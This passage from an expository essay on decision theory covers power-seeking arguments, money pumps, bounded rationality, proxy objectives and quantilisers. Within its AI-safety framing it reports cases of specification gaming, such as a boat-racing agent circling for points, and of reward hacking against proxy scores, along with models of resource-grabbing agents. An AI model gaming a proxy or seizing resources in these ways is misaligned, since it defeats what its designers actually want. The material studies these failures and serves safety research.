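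Gallow has said that anyone challenging his results should look at how he spreads probability over desires, though he chose the most natural way he could think of. He also doesn't know whether random desires would favour plans that gain power early. There may be more such plans, but they may also leave more to chance. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise finds an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He thinks the claim might have limited use for prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it.

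The theorem still holds, but these criticisms limit what we can conclude from it. It shows that making an agent a satisficer, or making its choices noisier, needn't remove a tendency that comes from the number of outcomes the agent can reach, but it doesn't show how hard a particular agent will keep working once it has nearly met its goal.

### Set points and deadlines

Besides penalising effort, designers can use set points that penalise excess, as in the homeostatic designs and the similar term that Vamplew and colleagues suggest for agents with a single goal. An agent with a set point has no reason to collect too much, but it still has a reason to check that it has the right amount. Many needs also return after they are met. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas gives the example of a person who has had enough novelty for one day but wants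 more the next. An agent with needs like this can stop acting only briefly, and it has a reason to secure its future supplies. Pihlakas also acknowledges that instrumental goals, such as saving money or guarding against future risks, may have no upper limit.

Deadlines deal with recurring needs by limiting how far ahead the agent cares. If the robot cares only about whether the apples are in the box at six o'clock, nothing it does later can affect its utility, so it has no reason to recount them at seven, even if recounting takes no effort. But the deadline gives it no reason to limit what it does before six, and if it doubts its clock, it may keep acting for a while after six.

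Agents with deadlines can still take resources from others. Thorstad discusses a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent has a finite number of steps to improve several regions of a universe. Each region contains bits, and the agent wants as many as possible to be unspent. It can restore a spent bit with one unit of energy, which it can get by permanently destroying an unspent bit anywhere.

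Suppose the agent cares only about region 1, which has ten spent bits, while region 2 has a hundred unspent ones. Given enough time, it will destroy ten bits in region 2 to restore the ten in region 1. It would do the same if it cared half as much about region 2 as about region 1. Thorstad objects that designers could give more weight to the region where people live.

Once region 1 is full, an agent that doesn't care about region 2 gains nothing by either destroying or sparing the other ninety bits, so either choice is consistent with its utility function.

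## How much does an agent lose by not maximising expected utility?

To measure how much an agent loses, we first have to choose a benchmark utility, the utility function we use to score its choices. For an expected-utility maximiser, we can use the function whose expectation it maximises, and by that benchmark it loses nothing. An agent that breaks the axioms doesn't maximise the expectation of any utility function, so we have to choose its benchmark some other way.

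### Three benchmarks

Someone outside the agent, such as its designer or owner, can supply the benchmark. Robert's hospital can count the lives he saves, whatever he was trying to achieve. People usually care about this kind of benchmark, but it doesn't measure coherence. For example, a chess program that always tries to lose can satisfy every axiom without ever winning a game.

We could instead measure an agent's loss using the utility function that best fits its own choices. Elliott, in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, shows how to assign utilities to agents who maximise expected utility for only a limited class of gambles. We might then use those utilities to score the agent's other choices. But if someone's only strict preferences form a cycle like the coffee drinker's, Elliott thinks we probably can't assign utilities to the three options.

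The remaining benchmark is resources. We measure the loss as the difference, in money or goods, between what the agent ended up with and what it could have had. The woman who pays three cents to get back the coffee she started with has lost three cents, and we can say this without knowing how much she cares about sugar. But this benchmark can't settle cases where an agent ends up with more of one thing and less of another.

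A choice is near-optimal if its expected benchmark utility is within some small, stated amount of the best attainable. The same choice can be near-optimal by one benchmark and very poor by another.

### Sharing six units among three goals

An agent has 6 units of some resource to divide among three equally important goals, with satiation points of 2, 3 and 4 units. Each goal's sub-utility is $\min(x/s, 1)$, where $x$ is the amount it gets and $s$ is its satiation point, and the benchmark is the total. Until a goal is full, each unit adds 1/2 to the total if it goes to the first goal, 1/3 if it goes to the second and 1/4 if it goes to the third. The best plan therefore fills the goals in that order. Here it is beside two simpler rules:

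| Rule | Units for each goal | Total | Share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the goals in order of value per unit | 2, 3, 1 | 2.25 | 100% |
| Give each goal the same amount | 2, 2, 2 | 2.17 | 96% |
| Satisfy each goal to the same degree | 1.33, 2, 2.67 | 2.00 | 89% |

The equal split differs from the best plan by one unit, which goes to the third goal instead of the second, so it loses 1/3 − 1/4, or about 0.08.

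With 9 units, the ranking of the two simpler rules reverses. Satisfying each goal to the same degree now fully satisfies all three and scores 3, the highest possible total. The equal split gives the first goal one unit more than it needs and the third goal one unit less, so it scores 2.75.

These percentages treat having nothing as zero, but the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. We could instead measure from the worst way of using up the 6 units, which is to put them all into one goal for a total of 1. The equal split then achieves 93% of the possible improvement, and equal satisfaction achieves 80%.

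An agent that satisfies its goals equally may still obey every axiom, because its utility function may be the lowest of the three sub-utilities in each outcome. By that measure, its own plan scores 0.67, the equal split 0.5, and the plan with the highest total 0.25. So the 11% loss in the table comes from a difference between two utility functions, not from incoherence.

The gap can be much larger. If the agent has 1,000 units, it uses 9 and leaves the other 991. This is the best possible result under its own utility function, but only 0.9% of the maximum under a benchmark that counts every unit equally and without limit. The percentage would be lower still if more units were available. The shortfall is a loss only if somebody wanted the unused units.

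### Agents that nearly satisfy the axioms

Many agents break the axioms only slightly. In *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) prove that such an agent's preferences are close to those of an expected-utility maximiser, and work out how close. They assume the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, so their results don't cover agents with preferential gaps or cyclic preferences like the coffee drinker's.

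As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction, suppose the agent finds each lottery $p$ exactly as good as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and let $u(p)$ be the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. If an expected-utility maximiser values one lottery at 0.8 and another at 0.4, it values a coin toss between them at 0.6. Chambers and Echenique allow the value of any such mixture to differ from the average of the two lotteries' values by less than some small number $\varepsilon$. They also assume that a higher chance of the best outcome is always better, and that no lottery is better than the best certain outcome or worse than the worst one.

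Their Theorem 1 states that there is then an expected-utility function $\ell$ that agrees with $u$ on every certain outcome and stays close to it elsewhere. For a lottery with $n$ possible outcomes, where $n$ is at least 2,

$$|u(p) - \ell(p)| < (n-1)\,\varepsilon.$$

To prove this, we build the lottery by mixing in one outcome at a time. Each mixture adds an error of less than $\varepsilon$, and it takes $n-1$ mixtures to include all the outcomes. As a partial converse, if $u$ and $\ell$ always differ by less than $\varepsilon$, the value of a mixture always lies within $3\varepsilon$ of the average.

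Theorem 2 relaxes the independence axiom directly. Suppose an agent is indifferent between $p$ and $q$. By independence, it should also be indifferent between a 50% chance of $p$ and a 50% chance of $q$, with the same third lottery otherwise. Chambers and Echenique let the agent require a slightly different chance of $q$, such as 51%, to be indifferent. If the adjustment is always less than $\varepsilon$, and there are $N$ possible outcomes in the whole problem, $u$ and $\ell$ differ by less than $N^2\varepsilon$.

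This is a much weaker guarantee. With three outcomes and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02, the first theorem limits the gap to 0.04 and the second to 0.18. With eight outcomes, the second theorem's limit is 1.28, which is useless because both functions lie between 0 and 1.

We can turn a gap between the functions into a limit on what the agent loses. Suppose $u$ and $\ell$ never differ by more than $\delta$. The agent chooses $a$, while $b$ is the best option according to $\ell$. Since the agent finds $a$ at least as good as $b$,

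$$\ell(a) \;\ge\; u(a) - \delta \;\ge\; u(b) - \delta \;\ge\; \ell(b) - 2\delta.$$

The agent therefore loses at most $2\delta$, as measured by the benchmark $\ell$. For example, if the gap is at most 0.04, taking the agent's choice instead of the best available option is at most as bad as lowering the chance of the best outcome by 8 percentage points. If either $a$ or $b$ is certain, the agent loses at most $\delta$, because the two functions agree on certain outcomes.

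This limit applies to a single choice, so an agent that makes a new choice every day might lose $2\delta$ every day, while an agent that chooses one plan for everything it will ever do can lose that much only once. The benchmark also comes from the agent's own preferences, so the theorems don't limit how badly the agent does by anyone else's preferences.

Chambers and Echenique illustrate the size of $\varepsilon$ with the Allais pattern, in which people take a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. They model it with cumulative prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people give distorted weights to probabilities. In this model, raising the 25% chance to 27% is enough to make the agent choose the $3,000 gamble, as independence requires if it prefers the sure $3,000. An adjustment of 0.02 therefore reconciles these choices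 with a relaxed version of independence.

That figure covers only the lotteries in the example, as they point out, so we can't use it as the $\varepsilon$ in either theorem. But we can use the same model to estimate what the agent loses. The model agent is indifferent between a sure $3,000 and about a 94% chance of $4,000. By that standard, a 25% chance of $3,000 is worth about a 23% chance of $4,000. The agent takes a 20% chance instead, so its inconsistency loses it the equivalent of about a 3% chance of $4,000.

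### Small mistakes near a smooth optimum

Suppose an agent divides a budget of 100 between two goals. Its benchmark utility is $\log x + \log y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the amounts it spends on each, so the best split is 50/50. The agent instead spends 55 on one goal and 45 on the other.

Maximising the sum of the logarithms is the same as maximising the product $xy$, which has fallen from 2,500 to 2,475. An agent that split its budget evenly could reach 2,475 with a budget of only 99.5. The mistake has therefore cost 0.5% of the budget. The same calculation for larger mistakes gives:

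| Split | Share of the budget wasted |
|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0% |
| 55/45 | 0.5% |
| 60/40 | 2.0% |
| 70/30 | 8.3% |
| 90/10 | 40% |

Doubling a small mistake roughly quadruples its cost. At the best split, the last unit spent on each goal is worth the same, so moving a tiny amount from one to the other changes almost nothing. If $U(e)$ is the utility after moving an amount $e$ away from the best split, its slope at $e = 0$ is zero, and

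$$U(0) - U(e) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,|U''(0)|\,e^2.$$

An agent that balances its goals only roughly can therefore be near-optimal without working out the exact rates at which to trade them off.

The argument fails if the benchmark has a corner at the best point. In the example with three goals and 6 units, an agent loses 0.025 by moving 0.1 units from the first goal to the third, and 0.05 by moving 0.2 units. The loss is proportional to the size of the mistake, so halving the mistake only halves the loss.

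An agent can lose much more when the utility function used as the benchmark has jumps. Suppose someone has 20 planks and wants to build two footbridges that need ten planks each. If they put 11 planks into one bridge and 9 into the other, they finish only one bridge and get half the value. With logarithmic goals, the same 55/45 split was equivalent to losing 0.5% of the budget.

### When small losses add up

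The coffee drinker loses three cents each time the trader takes her through her cycle of trades. After a thousand rounds she has lost $30, and her preferences between the cups give her no reason to stop. If an agent instead loses a fixed proportion of what it has left, each loss is smaller than the one before. If it loses 6% of its wealth every month, after a year it still has 48% of what it started with.

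Repeated bets can make a very small mistake expensive in the same way. Suppose someone starts with $1 and bets a fixed fraction of their money 100 times in a row. Each bet has a 60% chance of winning an amount equal to the stake, and otherwise they lose the stake. The table shows what they have if they win exactly 60 times, and what they can expect on average over all possible results:

| Fraction bet each time | After 60 wins and 40 losses | Average over all results |
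|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.50 | $7.24 |
| 20% | $7.49 | $50.50 |
| 25% | $6.56 | $131.50 |
| 40% | $0.78 | $2,200 |
| 100% | $0 | $83 million |

If the benchmark is the logarithm of final wealth, the best fraction to bet is 20%, as given by the Kelly criterion. Betting 25% instead costs the equivalent of about 0.13% of wealth per bet, which is near-optimal by most standards, but the loss grows to 12% over 100 bets. Someone who bets 40% typically ends up with less than they started with, even though the odds favour them on every bet.

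However, the policy that maximises expected wealth is to bet everything every time. An agent whose utility equals its money would follow this policy and satisfy all four axioms, but it would end up with nothing unless it won 100 bets in a row. Most people would call that outcome a disaster, even though the policy was the right choice by the agent's own utility function.

### Measuring waste in money

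Economists have studied the costs of inconsistency mostly through shopping, where prices make waste easy to count. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, give this example of a consumer who buys two goods in each of two periods:

| | Price of good 1 | Price of good 2 | Amounts bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 and 2 | $5 |
| Period 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 and 1 | $5 |

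In each period, the consumer buys more of whichever good is more expensive. They could have bought the same two baskets in the opposite order for $4 each and saved $2. A trader who knew their habits could make that $2 by selling them each basket when it was expensive and buying it when it was cheap.

The consumer's total loss is at least two dollars, whatever utility function we choose. Let $U$ score each basket in dollars, and suppose the consumer wants to maximise utility minus spending. Write $x^1$ and $x^2$ for the baskets bought in periods 1 and 2. In each period, the other basket was a dollar cheaper. Buying $x^2$ in period 1 would therefore have changed the consumer's utility minus spending by $U(x^2) - U(x^1) + 1$, and buying $x^1$ in period 2 would have changed it by $U(x^1) - U(x^2) + 1$. The utilities cancel when we add these changes, so the sum is 2 for any $U$.

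Lanier and colleagues prove that this holds for any list of purchases. The most that a trader could pump from the consumer equals both the utility the consumer lost, according to the best-fitting utility function, and the money the consumer wasted by that standard. The best-fitting function is chosen only from those that are continuous, rise with the amount of each good and have no increasing returns. In this setting, the benchmarks of resources and of the nearest utility function give the same answer.

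The result assumes that the consumer's tastes stay the same, so sensible people can look wasteful when their tastes change. Suppose someone buys one of each good when both cost $1, and two of each when both cost $2. A trader could make $2 from this pattern, but the second purchase might be for a festival, when the consumer wants more despite the higher prices. To avoid counting such cases, we can require that the trader not lose money in any period. This excludes the festival pump, because the trader loses $2 in the first period before making $4 in the second, but it still counts the earlier pump. Lanier and colleagues prove a matching equality for this stricter measure.

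The economist Sydney Afriat's efficiency index is an older measure, based on the fraction of a budget that a consumer spends effectively. We normally infer that a consumer prefers the basket they bought to any other basket they could have afforded, but these inferences can contradict each other. Afriat's index is the largest fraction $e$ for which they are consistent if we draw them only about baskets that cost no more than $e$ times what the consumer spent. In the first example, the alternative basket always cost $4 out of $5, so the index is 0.8 and the waste is 20%.

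Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, propose a money pump index, which is the money a trader could extract divided by what the consumer spent. Here it is 2/10, which is also 20%. But they show that the two indices can give very different results. In one version of their example, a consumer spends $1.20 on three baskets but could have bought the same three for 21 cents by changing the order. The money pump index is 82.5%. Afriat's index shows no waste, because two of the three comparisons are exact ties and dropping either one removes the contradiction.

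Echenique and colleagues applied both measures to the grocery purchases of 494 households in an American city between 1991 and 1993, grouped into 26 four-week periods. Of these, 396 made inconsistent choices at least once. The typical violation amounted to about 6% of spending by the money pump index ($12.80 out of an average monthly food bill of $213) and a little over 2% by Afriat's measure.

The 6% applies only to the periods involved in a violation. The median household had two violations, each between a pair of periods. If those involved four different periods, with similar spending in each, the household would have wasted about 1% of its food budget over the two years. That estimate may be too high, because the researchers knew the shelf prices but not always what people paid after using coupons. They found that such errors could account for all the violations, though they acknowledge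 that their test tends to miss real violations.

They also simulated households that divided their budgets among the goods at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 contradicted themselves, far fewer than among the real households. So a consumer can avoid contradictions without pursuing any goal. Someone who shops at random may do very badly at buying what their family wants to eat and still give a trader almost nothing to exploit.

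### Inconsistent betting odds

We can measure how incoherent beliefs are in a similar way. A bookmaker who pays 60 cents each for $1 tickets on heads and on tails is sure to lose 20 cents, as in the Dutch book argument. If the tickets were worth $10 and the odds stayed the same, the bookmaker would lose $2, although the odds would be no more inconsistent.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divide the sure loss by the size of the bets. They consider several ways to measure that size, and the answer depends on which one we use:

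| What we divide the 20 cents by | Amount | Rate of incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Face value of both tickets | $2.00 | 0.10 |
| Most the bookmaker could lose on each ticket, added up | $1.20 | 0.17 |
| Face value of the larger ticket | $1.00 | 0.20 |

They apply the second method to a common practice in statistics. A statistician has one noisy measurement of a quantity that is either 0 or 1, and always allows a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting 0, however precise the instrument is. If the two possible errors are equally bad, this policy is best only if the statistician was already about 76% sure of 0 when the instrument has a standard deviation of 1, or 67% sure when it has a standard deviation of 2. But the instrument's precision is no evidence about the quantity, so the statistician's prior confidence should not depend on it. Someone could exploit the difference by trading one test for another,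 guaranteeing a profit of up to 8.3% of the stakes.

Another approach measures how far someone's beliefs are from the nearest coherent ones. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares these distance measures with measures based on sure losses. It recommends one based on sure losses, along with a distance measure that corresponds to it.

None of these measures can be used to predict how much a bookmaker will lose in practice. If the coin is fair, the bookmaker above loses 10 cents on average for every ticket they buy. A second bookmaker pays 99 cents for the heads ticket and 1 cent for the tails ticket. These prices add up to $1, so nobody can guarantee a profit from them, and the rate of incoherence is zero. But this bookmaker loses 49 cents on average for every heads ticket they buy, and a customer who knows the coin is fair will sell them only heads tickets.

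### What competition prevents

The trader in a money pump usually has no rivals, and an example in Laibson's *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018) shows how much this matters. A woman has 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Her utility for each day is the logarithm of what she consumes, and she always counts later days half as much as the present one. Today she gives the next two days equal weight, and she wrongly expects to weight them equally tomorrow too.

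Today, a trader offers her a more even supply over the two later days, at the cost of some units overall. Tomorrow she cares more about that day than the next, so the trader offers to move some of it back, again at a cost. If competing traders make the offers, the prices are better:

| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
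| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader leaves her with less on each day and about 5.6% less in total. When traders compete, she makes two pointless trades and ends up where she started. Laibson also shows that she would lose nothing to the single trader if she predicted her own preferences correctly.

*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv 2007) proves that in competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. This holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour, as long as their utility is additive over time. An earlier version (Yariv and Laibson 2004) considers markets in which trading is costly. Sure losses are then plausible, but only for consumers who misjudge what they will do later.

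Competition among traders also weakens the case for expecting inconsistent agents to disappear. If rival traders protect an agent from money pumps, its inconsistency won't bankrupt it, and its losses won't give it a reason to change.

But a consumer can avoid every money pump and still regret trading. Suppose the same woman starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days. In a competitive market, she first trades for 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and then for 3, 2 and 1. She still has 6 units in total, and more today than she began with, so this is not a money pump. Yet on each of the three days, she prefers what she started with to what she ended up with. She would have been better off if she had never traded, or could have committed today to a plan for all three days.

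Competition also fails to protect people from costs they don't notice. Laibson describes a printer that cost $29.99 and used about $2,400 worth of ink over four years at the recommended 500 pages a month. In one survey, only 3% of buyers said they knew the ink price per page when they bought their printer. A rival that charged fairly and explained the hidden costs would gain little, because customers who understood them could buy the cheap product from the first company and avoid the expensive extras.

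## When does it pay not to maximise expected utility?

The losses so far were measured on the assumption that working out the best option takes no time or effort and that the agent is maximising the right thing. When either assumption is false, an agent that tries to maximise expected utility can do worse than one that doesn't try.

### Too many possibilities

*Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of a textbook on decision theory, gives the example of offering someone £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Saying "181 and 457" would win the money, and that answer follows from arithmetic the person already believes. An ideal expected-utility maximiser would therefore say it, but almost nobody could work it out in time.

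The work of maximising expected utility grows very quickly as an agent describes the world in more detail. A robot with beliefs about 50 independent yes-or-no questions has to distinguish $2^{50}$ possible worlds, about 1.1 quadrillion, and may need a probability and a utility for each. If its surroundings can be in any of 100 states at each step, there are $100^{10}$ possible ten-step histories.

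The robot can save work by making assumptions. If it cares about only 20 of the 50 questions, it needs utilities for about a million combinations. If each of those 20 also contributes separately to the total, it needs only 40 numbers, one for each possible answer. For the histories, if it assumes that each state depends only on the one before and that the odds never change, it needs about 10,000 probabilities. But the robot may choose badly if the assumptions are false, and *Bounded Rationality* notes that even with them there is usually too much to compute.

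Additive sub-utilities therefore have a practical advantage. An agent with 50 yes-or-no decisions, each affecting a different goal, can settle them one at a time. If the value of each decision depends on all the others, the agent may have to compare $2^{50}$ combinations. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) reports a proof that maximising expected utility is intractable (no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time) unless the utility function is strongly separable.

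The problem remains intractable even if the agent only has to act *as if* it maximised expected utility. Bales discusses the argument that an agent which always chose correctly would have solved the problem somehow. For example, an agent could look up its choices in a table, but someone would first have to work out the entries.

### Ranking by value for money

A simple rule can come very close to the best result. Suppose Robert, the hospital administrator, has 1,000 programmes to choose from and can't afford them all. There are about $10^{301}$ possible combinations. This is the knapsack problem, and no known method solves every version of it exactly and quickly.

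Robert instead ranks the programmes by lives saved per dollar, which takes about 10,000 comparisons, and funds them in order until he can't afford the next one. If no programme costs more than 1% of his budget $B$, he saves at least 99% as many lives as the best possible combination would.

To see why, let $S$ be what he has spent when he stops, $G$ the lives he has saved, and $r$ the lives per dollar of the first programme he couldn't afford. Every dollar he spent saved at least $r$ lives, so $G \ge rS$. Nothing further down the list saves more than $r$ lives per dollar, so the best combination saves at most $G + r(B-S)$. Therefore

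$$\frac{G}{\text{best}} \;\ge\; \frac{G}{G + r(B-S)} \;\ge\; \frac{rS}{rS + r(B-S)} \;=\; \frac{S}{B} \;\ge\; 0.99.$$

The last step holds because he stops only when less than 1% of the budget is left.

The rule does much worse when programmes are large. Suppose the budget is $10 million, one programme saves 66 lives for $6 million, and two others save 50 lives each for $5 million. Robert funds the first and then can't afford either of the others, which together would have saved 100 lives.

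### Choosing how to choose

A defender of expected utility can reply that Robert's rule is the best choice once we account for the effort of calculating. *Bounded Rationality* similarly argues that habits and heuristics may be efficient ways of maximising expected utility, so the theory predicts that agents should use them. One of its examples is catching a ball by moving so that the angle between you and the ball stays within a certain range, instead of computing where the ball will land.

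This is a good defence of expected utility as a standard for judging rules, but an agent using the best rule it can feasibly use may not choose the best available option. Robert saves 66 lives when he could have saved 100, and he would reject the plan that saves 66 if somebody showed him both. To predict what he will do, we need to know his rule as well as his utility function.

Second, finding the best rule also takes computation. Suppose an agent can turn left, turn right, or calculate which is better and then turn. If left is better and calculating takes effort, turning left at once beats calculating first, but the agent may not know that without calculating. It can't compare every method of choosing before it uses one, so at some point it must rely on a method that it hasn't compared with the alternatives. Evolution, a designer or a training process may have given it a good method, but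 not one that is guaranteed to be the best.

### Is it worth becoming impossible to exploit?

Bales doubts that it would be worthwhile for an agent to remove all the inconsistencies in its preferences, even if it could. The agent loses nothing from exploitation that never happens, and ordinary events will lead it through few of the losing sequences of choices that its preferences allow.

Full consistency also protects an agent less than it seems to. Real exploiters seldom rely on cyclic preferences. Employers use economic power, fraudsters use false information, investors profit from knowing more about the market, and states threaten force. All of these methods work against an agent that satisfies every axiom. Instead of working to make an agent's preferences consistent, developers could teach it about financial markets, which might save it more money. Bales acknowledges that developers with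 enough resources to do both might not face this trade-off.

He points out that successful institutions tolerate the possibility of cycles. Suppose a company board has three members who rank three plans as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each member's preferences are transitive, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. If the board votes on two plans and then votes between the winner and the third, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Z wins if the board starts with X and Y, and X wins if it starts with Y and Z.

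Democracies can produce cycles over time, because one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the next Z to X. Companies and countries face strong competition, yet many still make decisions by voting. Bales takes this as suggestive evidence that being exploitable does them little harm, or that voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. But a board could vote for years without its members disagreeing in a way that produces a cycle, so the company's survival doesn't show how much harm a cycle would do.

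A machine that builds its own successor has a further reason to keep a cycle in its preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a transitive successor must lack at least one of those preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to get A instead of C, which the original machine sees as paying for a worse outcome. This matters only if the original machine cares about outcomes regardless of which machine causes them.

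Bales concludes that we should expect pressure towards consistency mainly in situations that a machine often meets, or where someone is likely to exploit it. This conclusion is much weaker than the coherence argument's second premise, that a sufficiently capable agent will never follow dominated strategies.

### When the objective is only a proxy

Maximising can also go wrong when computation is unlimited. Designers often can't write down everything they care about, so they give a machine a proxy, which is an objective that only approximates what they want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, which scored more points than finishing the race.

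*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A text generator can produce three outputs, and the proxy is 60% true value and 40% a misleading feature:

| Output | How often the generator produces it | True value | Misleading feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

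The proxy's correlation with true value is 0.88 on ordinary outputs, so someone who tested it on those would think it worked well. But a system that maximises the proxy always produces output 3, which has the lowest true value. This is worse than using the unmodified generator, whose outputs have an average true value of 0.74.

The problem is the function the system maximises. An agent that maximised expected true value, allowing for the chance that the proxy was wrong about rare outputs, might well choose output 1. But it could do this only if someone could specify how the proxy was likely to fail.

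An imperfect proxy doesn't always cause this problem. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study systems that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that their analysis allows true reward to improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve, although they call a rise followed by a fall an inevitable property of a broad class of such methods. A proxy that always scores five points too high still ranks every answer correctly. The problem comes from errors that optimisation selects for. In one case, rewriting a prompt raised a system's score for rationale alignment from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking wording, without making the system more precise at identifying defects.

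The results reviewed in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) suggest that whether it helps to choose options with very high proxy scores depends largely on how common extreme errors in the proxy are. It still helps if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors. When extreme errors are more common, a very high score is more likely to be a mistake, and further optimisation can become useless or harmful.

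Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed, misspecified objective tends to bring about a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes.

### Quantilisers

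The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser as one way to limit how hard an agent optimises. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each is. It ranks them by expected utility according to the proxy, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 0.1$, it picks from the top 10%. With $q = 1$, it imitates the trusted distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0, it approaches always choosing the highest-ranked action in the distribution.

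Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution, and let $c(a) \ge 0$ be a hidden cost that the proxy leaves out. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of $q$, so the quantiliser divides their probabilities by $q$ to make them add up to 1, and never picks the rest. Its probability $Q(a)$ of choosing any action is therefore at most $\gamma(a)/q$, and

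$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected hidden cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution, and proving this doesn't require knowing which actions are costly.

Suppose the trusted distribution consists of trades that a human broker might make, and one in 10,000 of these trades causes $1 million of damage that the proxy ignores. The broker's expected hidden cost is $100 per trade. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ has an expected hidden cost of at most $1,000 per trade, even if every damaging trade is in the top 10%. A maximiser would cause $1 million of damage every time if the trade with the highest proxy score were damaging.

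The best value of $q$ depends on how the proxy fails. In the example with three outputs, a quantiliser gets these results:

| Fraction $q$ | Chance of output 3 | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 0.02 or less | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate optimisation removes output 2 without making output 3 common. But someone who knew only the proxy scores couldn't tell that 0.5 was a better choice than 0.05.

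*New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work by her then employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that quantilisers might avoid a problem with satisficers, which may turn themselves into maximisers. If the trusted distribution gives a one-in-a-million chance of building a maximiser, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of building one. This protection depends on how safe the distribution is, however. If it consists of a person's actions and 5% of those are disastrous, up to half of the same quantiliser's actions could be.

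### The price of caution

If the proxy is right, the quantiliser loses the difference between the utility of the best action and the average utility of the top fraction. This loss may be small. When the actions' utilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ averages 0.95, compared with 1 for the best action.

The loss from quantilising can also be very large. Suppose one trade in 10,000 earns $1 million, the rest earn nothing, and there are no hidden costs. A maximiser earns $1 million, while a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ picks the good trade once in 1,000 attempts and earns $1,000 on average. If no action has negative utility, the inequality that limits the quantiliser's hidden costs also limits its expected utility to at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution.

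The guarantee also assumes that what the proxy leaves out is never very good. Suppose the proxy misses a large benefit of one action and an equally large harm from another, and a person takes both equally often, so the two effects cancel out. If the beneficial action has a low proxy score and the harmful one a high score, the quantiliser drops the first and may take the second ten times as often as the person does. Carey proves that when the effects the proxy misses can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

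Carey also tested quantilisers on a car that had to climb a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game, training them on human demonstrations. In all three tasks, programs that maximised the proxy scored well on it but badly on the true objective. The hopping robot, for example, was rewarded for leaning forward and fell over. Quantilisers did better than the maximisers in every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$. In the other two they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only task where they had a theoretical guarantee. That guarantee is for an exact quantiliser, while Carey's quantilisers were approximations learned from a limited number of demonstrations.

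### Many steps

MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual moves in a row, and a person makes each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance of all five is one in 10 billion. A quantiliser that chooses each move separately with $q = 0.1$ could make each one with a probability of 10%, raising the chance of disaster to one in 100,000. In general, it can make a sequence of $n$ moves up to $(1/q)^n$ times as likely.

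The bound stays at $1/q$ if each step's hidden cost depends only on what the agent does at that step, because the costs then add up. It also stays at $1/q$ if the agent quantilises once over whole plans, but then the agent can't be very selective at each step. With $q = 0.1$ and a ten-step plan, an agent that spread the selection evenly would keep the top 79% of actions at each step, since $0.79^{10}$ is about 0.1.

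*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilising to an agent that moves through a finite set of states and whose reward includes an unknown penalty. The running time of its algorithm grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilising is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. But a fine-grained description of the world may have too many states for either to be practical.

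### How far to trust a proxy

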